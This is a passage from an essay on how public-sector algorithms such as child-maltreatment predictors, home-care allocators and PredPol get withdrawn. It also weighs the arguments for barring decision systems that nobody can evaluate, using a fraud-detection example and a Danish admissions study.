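Publicity clearly helped to get systems withdrawn. Oregon had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and within two weeks the state decided to halt it. Algorithms in consumer products were withdrawn faster than those that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Independent audits could also be very effective, but outsiders often lacked the access to do them. Before a new system for allocating home care began in Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers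 got round this by working with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimating how the system would affect them.

Courts and regulators were much slower, often taking years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care budgets, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. A similar system in Arkansas lasted three years. When a court ruled against it, officials rushed to train human assessors because they had no other way to allocate care. The state paid $460,000 to three people, but hundreds of others received no money, and the system's developer didn't pay anything.

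Most organisations that abandoned an algorithm did not reopen the decisions already made with it. After protests, however, British exam boards replaced every grade an algorithm had assigned with one based on teachers' assessments. Products also remained in use elsewhere after an organisation dropped them. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, the company behind it changed its name and continued operating.

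Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documents, so their sample probably overstates how much publicity matters. It can't show how many systems organisations drop quietly, or how many bad ones nobody notices. But it gives little reason to hope that operators will find and remove bad systems without outside pressure.

### Whether to bar systems that nobody can evaluate

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger rule would forbid deploying a black box if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. Neither rule would cover a readable points table whose recall nobody has measured. A wider rule would bar any system judged "not evaluable" and suspend any system that needs redesign until the redesign is complete.

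The best argument for such a bar is that an untested system's mistakes harm people other than those who gain from it. The city saves staff time and the firm earns a fee, while the cleaner loses her benefit. A bar would also settle the burden of proof before anyone was harmed, while the system is still easy to drop. After a few years, the operator may have forgotten how to manage without it, as happened in Arkansas. Johnson and colleagues add that new bans on particular kinds of algorithm take far less time and money than lawsuits under existing law. A general bar would have less of this advantage, because somebody would have to work through the list of claims for every system to tell whether it can be evaluated, whereas it is easy to tell whether a police force uses facial recognition.

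Opponents can fairly ask what the city would do instead. It still has to pick 1,000 claims to investigate, and every other method makes mistakes as well. If caseworkers without the score find fraud in 14 per cent of the claims they pick, as in the earlier example of a trial, the choices compare like this:

| How the city picks 1,000 claims | Frauds found | Honest people investigated |
|---|---|---|
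| The network | 200 | 800 |
| A points table with five fields | 190 | 810 |
| Caseworkers' own judgement | 140 | 860 |
| A lottery | 20 | 980 |

If the city drops the network and returns to hunches, it will find 60 fewer frauds and investigate 60 more honest people. The Danish admissions study shows a similar risk in abandoning models. When Nielsen and colleagues simulated a 10 per cent cut in places, the students whom the models ranked lowest had a graduation rate at least 9.8 percentage points below that of the students with the lowest grades. A ban on all models would have kept a worse ranking in use. But researchers could check the Danish models against what students later did, so a ban limited to systems that nobody can evaluate would not have applied to them.

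Opponents also point out that some evidence appears only once a system is in use. A strict bar would stop the city from trying a score, because nobody can count missed frauds before the score has flagged anyone. Rudin concedes that her own stronger rule could discourage firms from working on useful products if lawmakers applied it too broadly. A time-limited trial answers most of these objections. The city could use the score on a random half of its claims for a year, fund random checks in advance, and stop automatically unless the results supported the firm's claims. Busuioc mentions calls for a moratorium on facial recognition, which would also suspend a technology without banning it permanently.

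The case for barring a system is strongest when it can take away someone's income or liberty and the operator has an alternative that people can test. The city has such an alternative in the points table, though using it would mean catching about ten fewer frauds a year. Any replacement, including caseworkers' judgement, should be checked against the same list of claims. If no alternative passes, the operator can make less depend on the result. For example, a city that knows little about how well its score works could use it to choose whom to phone and offer help with reporting income. A call to the wrong person would waste ten minutes. Such a call would have given the cleaner a chance to mention her sister's loans before anyone suspected her of fraud.
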